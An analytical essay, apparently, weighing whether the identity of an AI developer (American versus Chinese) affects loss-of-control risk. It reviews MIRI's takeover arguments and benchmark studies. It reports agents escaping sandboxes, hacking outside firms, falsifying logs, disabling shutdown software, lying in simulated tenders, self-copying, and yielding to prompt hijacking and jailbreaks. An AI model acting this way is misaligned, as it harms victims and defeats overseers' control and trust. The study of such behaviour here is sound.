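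Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells a story about Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the planet with power plants. Better precautions might have stopped it at several points. For example, Sable's developer could have guarded the weights more closely, or become alarmed when Sable began thinking in a language its interpreters could not follow. Cheap language models could have searched its memory and emails for signs of a plot. Kraus also doubts that a moderately superhuman system could easily invent microscopic factories that copy themselves.

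Other AI systems might help resist a rogue one, since billions of capable agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might collude and exclude people. The defence therefore depends on alignment too, although Kraus notes that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

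The Argument agrees with the book on this point. The reviewer, a parent, compares plans to trap a superintelligence with a five-year-old's plans to deceive adults, which fail because the child doesn't know that the parents can text each other. The reviewer also doubts that people would carry out a good containment plan if they had one, since so many already run AI-written code unsupervised on their own computers. These points are strong for a system as far above us as adults are above small children, but much weaker for the moderately superhuman systems that would probably come first if progress were gradual.

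Several of Kraus's precautions are up to the developer. If they work, a developer that takes them would catch a misaligned system that a developer without them would miss, so two developers with equally misaligned systems could have very different chances of disaster.

### Why the damage would cross borders

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), an article for *Time*, describes superintelligence as a technology that "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone in the United States, China and everywhere else. MIRI contrasts artificial superintelligence (ASI) with ordinary weapons, which give an advantage to whoever builds them. It says that you don't have the ASI but "the ASI has you".

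*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a less dramatic reason. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a single cluster of a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips. A government that discovered a dangerous model on its territory and deleted it could not prove to other governments that no copy survived.

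Barnett concludes that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten the whole world wherever it was developed. This is convincing for a system that can copy itself, find computers to run on and do enormous harm, but less so for weaker systems. Barnett allows that some self-copying systems might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. A faulty system that never left its developer's machines would mostly hurt the developer and its customers. However, he counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly help to build a harmful successor, so a failure that looks local could still matter to other countries.

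### Why extra care might not help

People who accept all this often conclude that the most responsible developer should build the AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that conclusion in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI's preferences "aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest", so an engineer can't make a system kind just by being kind.

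Proponents illustrate the point with Chernobyl. The reactor's operators had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, and they caused a disaster by neglecting the manuals, which more conscientious operators would have followed. AI engineers have no such manual because nobody understands how these systems work internally well enough to write one, so even conscientious engineers have no particular steps to follow.

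MIRI cites a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI admitted then that its existing methods would not scale to the task, and it disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had deprived the work of resources. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, since few people can recognise a sound proposal and many have reasons to oversell their own.

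The OpenAI episode shows that a leading developer neglected alignment research, which is a reason to think that such neglect is common. It doesn't show that the research would have failed with proper funding. If MIRI is right that developers are lax about security and alignment, one developer could still be less lax than another. MIRI's argument also requires that no developer could do well enough to make a difference, which depends on how difficult alignment is.

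A dispute over the book's title shows the same gap. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a forum post that abbreviates the book's title, argues that techniques similar to present ones could probably produce AIs as reasonable and benevolent as the author's friends. One reply calls this pedantic, comparing it to objecting that a nuclear power could launch most of its missiles without killing a billion people because they could all land in the sea. The reply treats the title as a forecast of what would happen, which is easier to defend because it can be true even if a safe method exists. But if a safe method exists, some developers may be more likely than others to find and use it.

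A careful developer can also halt when it sees a warning, and it will not lose control of a system it declines to build. MIRI grants this but replies that the halt "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". That is a good reason to doubt that one careful company can make the world safe by itself, but no reason to think it is as dangerous as an incautious one.

Events in the years before superintelligence could make developers more or less alike. Kraus finds the world of the Sable story implausibly passive. The AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it without question. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. In reality, job losses, scams or a bioterrorist attack might alarm the public and lead governments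 to act before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus says would need its own book to assess. Common rules could bring careless developers closer to careful ones, but a panic that led one government to regulate and another to race would widen the differences between developers.

### Everyone is exposed, but not everyone is equally likely to cause it

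Yudkowsky wrote in the *Time* article that "we all live or die as one". It is hard to dispute that everyone would suffer from a runaway superintelligence, and most people who want their own country to lead in AI can accept this. Developers could still differ in how likely they are to cause such a disaster.

Research on dangerous viruses carries a similar shared risk. An outbreak that began in a laboratory in any country could reach all the others, so everyone is exposed to every laboratory's mistakes. This does not imply that all laboratories are equally likely to leak. If anything, the exposure gives people a reason to care about how a foreign laboratory runs its ventilation, since they would share the consequences of a failure without a say in the precautions.

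Sharing the danger also does not guarantee that everyone will be careful. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a state that thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some government might be reckless enough to take that gamble. Its rivals would face the same 5 percent chance of death but might not share the wealth.

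Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the real odds are nothing like this. They call AI development a "race to suicide" and expect that leaders who understood this would stop and would want others to stop. They propose an international ban to achieve this. But leaders act on the odds they believe in. If ten governments can build a superintelligence and nine of them think it would be suicide, the tenth can still kill everyone. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the technology, the identity of a government or developer could affect whether anyone builds the system, though it would make little difference to what happened afterwards.

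### The difficulty of alignment decides much of the dispute

The figures below are invented to illustrate the disagreement. They give the chances that a careful developer and a careless one would each lose control of systems of equal capability if alignment turned out to be easy, moderately hard or very hard.

| Difficulty of alignment | Careful developer fails | Careless developer fails | Difference |
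|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Middling | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Very hard | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The developer matters most in the middle row, where alignment is hard enough that careless developers usually fail but careful ones usually succeed. If alignment is easy, even careless developers usually manage it, and if it is very hard, even careful ones usually fail, so the choice of developer changes the risk much less. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how American and Chinese companies behave and still disagree about whether it matters which of them trains the system, if one is sure of the middle row and the other is sure of the bottom row.

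If loss of control killed all 8.3 billion people alive, lowering its probability by even four percentage points would save about 330 million lives on average. But in the bottom row, replacing the careless developer with the careful one removes only those 4 points of risk, while not building the system removes 99. This is why MIRI puts its effort into stopping everyone and regards a contest over who goes first as a distraction. In the middle row, the replacement removes 30 of the 40 points, so someone with a more moderate view of alignment might reasonably spend a lot of effort on the contest.

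In the top row, both developers would probably end up with an obedient system. So someone who thinks alignment is easy can still care very much about the builder's nationality, but their concern would be misuse.

Most people are unsure which row is correct. A reader who gives each row a one-third chance should expect the choice of developer to change the risk by 12 points, the average of 2, 30 and 4. A reader who gives the bottom row 90 percent and splits the rest equally should expect 5.2 points, and one who gives the middle row 80 percent and splits the rest equally should expect 24.6. Anthropic has strong reason to find out which row is correct, but it has not settled on one. *Core Views on AI Safety* describes the company's research plan, which is meant to cover the whole range from easy safety problems to extremely difficult ones.

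Some readers of Yudkowsky's article doubted that the middle row, where careful work makes the difference, exists. In a discussion under extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one commenter argued that a superintelligence will escape whatever people do if intelligence is as powerful as Yudkowsky believes, and that alignment efforts are unnecessary if AI is easy to contain. He suspected that cases in between might be very rare, and thought the evidence favoured easy containment. Another commenter had seen no evidence that alignment was trivial and hoped for something in between. Neither had data, but if the middle row is as rare as the first commenter suspects, we can learn little about which developer to fear from their safety efforts.

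The example counts every failure of control, even if people contain the system before it causes a catastrophe. If they could contain half of these systems, every difference in the table would halve. The example also assumes that the careful developer replaces the careless one. If both train a system in the middle row and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 46 percent. The careful developer then reduces the danger only if it helps in some other way, such as by using its obedient system to contain the rogue one.

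At least one researcher has published estimates that resemble the middle row. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sets out five scenarios with progressively less political will and safety effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in the best scenario and 75 percent in the worst, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. This 68-point gap is more than twice the largest one in the table. The estimates are one person's judgments, and part of the gap reflects what governments and the wider world do, which a single developer cannot control. The estimates also compare levels of effort, not countries, so they support preferring American or Chinese developers only to the extent that one group does more to make its systems safe.

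## Whether models from different developers misbehave in the same ways

If careful developers can make safer systems, their models might already behave somewhat better than other developers' models. Researchers have tested this by giving models from several companies the same task and counting how often each does something harmful. Evidence also came from outside the laboratory in 2026, when several companies' own agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, and work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Today's agents are far weaker than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so this is only indirect evidence about who would lose control of one.

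### An office assistant under threat

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Agentic misalignment means that an agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for rather than fail at its goal. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the study as the foundation of work on the problem but describes its three scenarios as contrived. They also put the models under immediate time pressure, so a model may have reacted to the urgency as much as to the threat.

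Zhang and colleagues wrote 35 more realistic scenarios, set in seven industries such as finance and healthcare. In each, the model plays an office assistant with two or three easy tasks. While reading its emails and files, it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond improperly, for instance by deceiving its operators or bypassing a safety control. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on ten models, or 875 runs per model, and had another model, GPT-5 mini, decide which responses were harmful. A human expert who reviewed 105 responses mostly agreed with GPT-5 mini, though it sometimes interpreted neutral phrases as malicious.

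Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted harmfully in 0.2 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.1 percent. The rate was 36.3 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20 and ranged from 4.2 to 18.5 percent for OpenAI's four models. DeepSeek-R1, the only Chinese model, had a rate of 33.1 percent, about ten points above the average of the nine American models but below the rates of Grok and both of Google's models.

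DeepSeek-R1 is only one model, so its result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. It also came out in January 2025, well before the others. Newer models seem to do better, since the rate fell from 12.5 percent in GPT-5.4 to 4.2 percent in GPT-5.5, and from 7 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2 percent in its successor. A current DeepSeek model might therefore do better than R1. Google's models were recent, so age doesn't explain their results.

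The behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model acted harmfully in more than 1.3 percent of runs. When they removed only the threat, Gemini 3.1 Pro still acted harmfully in 34.5 percent of runs, and two of OpenAI's smaller models did so slightly more often than when the threat was present. So the opportunity alone was sometimes enough for these models to misbehave. The models also did not always seem to understand what they were doing. Gemini 3 Flash acted harmfully in 54.6 percent of runs, but its written reasoning showed a full understanding of the situation in only about 30 percent.

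### Tests from Shanghai

Researchers in Toronto led AM-Bench, and some Chinese readers might suspect that Western tests favour Western models. A Chinese institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), ran its own tests on 18 Chinese and Western models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It compared the results with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. On deception and self-replication, most also stayed below the yellow line, except for some models trained to reason at length.

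Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in a later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested newer models for bad habits that agents pick up from experience. Each agent had a memory of past jobs and their ratings, which it could consult when a similar job came up. A customer service agent might, for example, start offering unauthorised refunds because past refunds had earned high ratings. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

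Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave an unsafe response. The other three American models gave one in 62.5 to 77.5 percent of cases, and the seven Chinese models in 65 to 80 percent. The Chinese models' average rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the American models', but the gap shrinks to two points if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is excluded.

Liu and colleagues then added written safety instructions to the agents' prompts and ran the test again. The average unsafe rate fell from 54 to 32 percent for the American models but only from 74 to 65 percent for the Chinese ones, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS got worse. This time the gap remains when Claude is excluded, at 23 points. This is the clearest sign in any of these tests of a difference between the countries, though it is based on 40 cases and 11 models.

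Another test asked agents to keep an online service running while a separate program kept shutting parts of it down. An agent could start extra copies of itself, or escape by setting up an independent copy that the program was not targeting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70 percent of runs, the highest rate of any model. DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in none, so two models from one company differed by 50 percentage points, when the largest gap between any two models was 70. However, the agents were instructed to keep the service available, so a high escape rate partly reflects competence, and a model that never escaped may not have worked out how.

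The model that appears more manipulative on one test can appear less manipulative on another that sounds similar. Liu and colleagues had each model try to change another model's mind. When the subject was a public vote, ByteDance's Doubao succeeded 94.4 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 77.4 percent of the time. When the aim was to reverse an attitude on a controversial topic, Claude succeeded 98.8 percent of the time and Doubao 82.2 percent.

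Some failures look the same whoever made the model. Liu and colleagues took open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and trained them further on wrong answers about mathematics, code or medicine. All four became more dishonest on unrelated subjects. Alibaba's model became about 30 points more dishonest even when bad medical answers made up only 1 percent of the added data. The effect comes from the training method these companies share, which supports MIRI's point that developers do not directly choose what a model learns. But developers can still clean their data, and cleaner data somewhat reduced the dishonesty in this experiment.

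### The gap between countries and the gaps within them

The table compares American and Chinese models in five of these tests. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, the next three from Liu and colleagues, and the last from Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 edition. Each average weights every model, or every setting of a model, equally.

| What the test counted | American average | American range | Chinese average | Chinese range |
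|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts as an office assistant | 23% | 0.2–62.1% | 33% | One model |
| Unsafe acts learned from memory | 54% | 0–77.5% | 74% | 65–80% |
| The same, after safety instructions | 32% | 0–57.5% | 65% | 52.5–82.5% |
| Starting copies of itself | 65% | 0–100% | 56% | 0–100% |
| Changing another model's vote | 70% | 56.8–84.4% | 82% | 57.1–97.2% |

In every row, the American models differ more from one another than the two averages do. So a hospital choosing an agent would learn more from the model's name than from its country of origin. Swapping a Gemini model for a Claude model changes the AM-Bench rate by about 50 to 60 points, compared with ten points for swapping the average American model for DeepSeek-R1.

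The Chinese average is nevertheless worse in four of the five rows, and it would be wrong to dismiss that as noise. But it doesn't establish actor-dependence, because that requires comparing equally capable systems, and these tests used whatever models were available, some of them small or old. Alibaba also supplied most of the Chinese entries in the last two rows, eight of ten in one and nine of eleven in the other.

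As MIRI objects, a misaligned model might also get a low score by behaving well only while it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the model discover the threat in passing, but nobody can be sure they succeeded. The tests also don't show how well models resist malicious requests and hijacking, where models from different countries may differ more.

### Agents that broke out

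In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. The following week OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

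Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) collects similar disclosures that other companies made soon afterwards. Anthropic found that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations during tests of hacking ability, because somebody had left internet access on by mistake. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in publicising American failures, but here it repeats what the companies admitted.

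In trials of seven models, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the trials allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. To see the most the models could do, the institute had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters. It found no evidence of real harm.

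Experts disagree about what the breakouts mean. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted by Xinhua, says the case he was discussing happened only because people had deliberately turned the safeguards off, so it was not an AI going rogue by itself. In ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the testing organisation Palisade Research, says he thinks the OpenAI models understood that the company did not want them to hack anyone outside the test, but did it anyway.

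Both could be right. Turning off the safeguards explains why the models were willing to hack, as the exercise required, but not why they ignored its limits. If Ladish is right that they understood those limits, the company had failed to make the models respect them, and a safety filter would only have hidden that failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both employ many safety researchers, and Anthropic's founders made safety its central purpose, but both companies' agents still broke into other people's computers. These break-ins are strong evidence against the idea that a system is under control because a reputable American company is running it, but much weaker evidence that safety work makes no difference, since nobody knows how often the same agents would have escaped from a careless company.

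### What has come to light in China

The closest parallel that a Chinese developer has reported in its own model involves ROME, an agent model from a team linked to Alibaba. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the developers found that ROME had connected to an outside server without permission and then tried to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, describes the model's training environments as "secure, sandboxed", and OpenAI had been just as confident that its own environments were secure.

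In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents about agents that run on Chinese models. The Straits Times carried it as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. At least 20 studies since 2025 described deception, self-copying or attempts to get past restrictions. In one, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities to win a simulated business tender, and lied more when told to try again. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, and some of the experimenters were not Chinese.

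Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". If he is right, Chinese companies may have avoided an incident like the one at Hugging Face partly because their agents were not yet good enough at hacking.

An informal group of outside researchers named Swarmchasers spotted a later case, which Thorbecke describes in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion. A fleet of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent was trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. The agents tried to get around the protections of Alibaba's map service and probed protected systems, but the researchers found no sign that they had got into private ones. Tencent then confirmed that the activity came from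 tests of other companies' models. It described them only as third-party models, so the case does not show which developer, or even which country, trained them.

### Why counts of incidents do not rank countries

A simple count would make American developers look worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into outside systems, and Reuters found no comparable escape by a Chinese agent. But the public hears about an incident only at the end of a chain:

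public incidents ≈ n × q × d × s

Here n is the number of times a developer runs its agents, q is the chance that a run goes seriously wrong, d is the chance that somebody notices, and s is the chance that the incident then becomes public. Only q measures how dangerous the agents are.

Suppose developer A runs its agents a million times and one run in 100,000 goes wrong, causing ten incidents. If 80 percent are noticed and 75 percent of those become public, the public hears about six. Developer B runs its agents half as often, but four runs in 100,000 go wrong, causing 20 incidents. If a quarter are noticed and a fifth of those become public, the public hears about one. A then has six times as many public incidents, even though B's agents go wrong four times as often per run. These numbers are invented, but several of the real differences between developers probably skew public incident counts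 in the same direction.

American companies run more capable agents and test them hard for hacking skills, which gives the agents more chances to break out. The Straits Times notes that Chinese companies have not faced the same public scrutiny or warnings from whistleblowers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had incidents like OpenAI's, because they might not become public. Disclosing risks can also help a company's business. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

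The lack of reported incidents from China is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular Chinese developer had a serious incident this year, and a 20 percent chance that such an incident would become public. If no incident is reported, they should still put the probability that one occurred at about 44 percent.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred when an incident would have a victim abroad. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and Swarmchasers found the zoo agents without Tencent's help. A Chinese agent that broke into a large foreign company would have a fair chance of being detected, whatever its developer wanted, although the victim might not be able to tell whose agent it was. Misbehavior confined to a developer's own machines could stay secret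 indefinitely in either country.

Anthropic's record shows that counts of misbehavior are a poor guide to a company's models in general. Its Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful acts in AM-Bench, while its Mythos 5 committed 17 of the 19 breaches in the British trials. These results do not conflict, because Mythos 5 is much better at hacking and was running with some filters off. A weaker model might be just as likely to try to leave a test but fail. Anthropic could look like the safest developer or the most dangerous, depending on which result is cited.

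Better counts would require rules that make companies report incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

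## How much safety work American and Chinese developers do

A common argument for keeping Chinese companies behind is that they do less safety work than American ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish far more safety work than any Chinese company, but Meta and xAI are much closer to the Chinese companies. Outsiders don't know what any of these companies spends on safety, and incident counts are a poor guide to how careful developers are.

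### What outsiders can measure

Safety effort is the staff, computing power and testing that a developer devotes to making a model safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. A company's internal accounts might show all four, but no leading developer publishes them. Outsiders mostly see what the effort produces, such as test results, research papers and safeguards that work or fail. They can also read safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

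Even with full accounts of developers' safety work, people could disagree about who does more, depending on whether they compare shares or totals. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Suppose Chinese developers used 8 percent of their computing power for safety and American developers used 2 percent. The Chinese share would be four times as large, but the Americans would still do four times as much safety computing. The total probably matters more for discovering how to align a very capable system, since the discovery takes about the same amount of computing whoever makes it. The share may matter more for routine testing, because a company with more models has more to test. A company that does little safety research of its own can also use others' discoveries, since an engineer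 in Hangzhou, for example, can read Anthropic's published research for free.

By one count, leading Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine had one by launch day. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

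The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so most of the 857 cannot have been flagship models. The count also starts in 2021, when few companies anywhere published such results, and has no American figure for comparison. The companies may have run tests they kept private. Still, nine results by launch day is very few for nine companies over almost six years, even if only their most important models needed testing.

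### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. They used public documents, test results and news reports, and sent every company a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0.

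The table shows the summer scores alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. It also shows the summer grades for four of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, "current harms" covers test performance and real incidents, and "existential safety" covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

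| Developer | Country | Score, December 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
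| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies averaged 1.78 in the summer and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI averaged 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese companies, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The institute concluded that "inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one". The low scores in both countries support that conclusion, but the top three companies are all American.

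The gap between the national averages grew from 0.83 points in December to 1.04 in the summer, as the Chinese average fell by 0.3. This is only weak evidence that Chinese companies became less careful, because the panel changed between editions and the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. The biggest falls were also not confined to China, since DeepSeek and xAI both lost a little over half a point.

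The Chinese companies did worst where the grade depends mainly on documents. All three failed risk assessment because they gave the reviewers little of substance to assess. On current harms, Zhipu and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI. Alibaba's models did better on safety tests than the reviewers expected, while xAI failed after reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. The comparison may slightly favour the Chinese companies, because harms are more likely to become public in the US, where victims can sue and newspapers can report the lawsuits. Still, it suggests that a company can have very little safety documentation without its products doing worst on current harms.

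The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. It also had to assume that official statements were true. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the five that returned the questionnaire. One indicator gives credit for reporting to a process set up by the G7, which does not include China. To reduce this kind of bias, the institute gave its seven reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each area. One of the reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

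In December, the Future of Life Institute found that Chinese firms had "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western ones because China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary national standards on managing risk. The reviewers were less impressed in the summer. They thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the law rather than the companies' own initiative, and one called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

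Whether a company is careful by choice may matter less than the reviewers imply. If a rule makes an indifferent company report an accident, the report is as useful as one filed voluntarily. American companies can also easily withdraw their voluntary promises. According to the summer Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some said they did so because competitors might not pause. A better objection to relying on the Chinese rules is that labeling a synthetic video doesn't stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

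The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to loss of control, and the best American companies got only a D+. Reviewers called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". OpenAI told the institute that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad use inside the company, and a system that might escape could already have done so by then. The difference between a D+ and an F matters most if alignment is moderately hard. The grades measure effort against the experts' idea of good practice, and nobody knows how much a higher grade reduces the chance of losing control.

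### American tests of Chinese models

Testers can also attack the models themselves instead of grading documents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, does this in two main ways. In a hijacking test, testers hide malicious instructions in emails or files that an agent works through, and record whether it follows them. In a misuse test, they ask the model directly for harmful help, sometimes using a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around its refusals.

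In September 2025, CAISI reported on its tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents running on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow hidden malicious instructions. That ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since the rates could be 12 percent and 1 percent, or 60 percent and 5 percent. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

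Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked Zhipu's model. CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

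The same weakness appeared in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested jointly in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out hacking operations. The model was also much worse at these tasks than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

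These results don't isolate the safety work done in training. CAISI tested the American models with all of their developers' outer defences switched on, including separate programs that screen requests on sensitive subjects. It ran the Chinese models from their published weights without adding such defences. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 or rent Claude, but it partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own online services might have produced different results. A skilled user can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model, so these tests give a lower limit on how easily people could misuse one.

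The evaluator also has a stake in the result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports to China. When the DeepSeek report came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In its AI plan, the Trump administration asks CAISI to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, so CAISI may look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

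CAISI has nevertheless published results that did not help its minister's case. The GLM-5.2 report credits a Chinese company with real progress on hijacking. In 2025 CAISI said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. American researchers outside government have found similar weaknesses. The safety organisation FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but its safeguards were brittle under attack.

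Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, stresses that V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas.

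Any national loyalties Fangcun and CAISI have would be opposed, yet both found that newer Chinese models are safer than older ones and still have serious gaps. In November 2026, however, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Such hidden flaws are possible, but American models could have them too, and a good test result could never refute the warning.

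### Promises, standards and research in China

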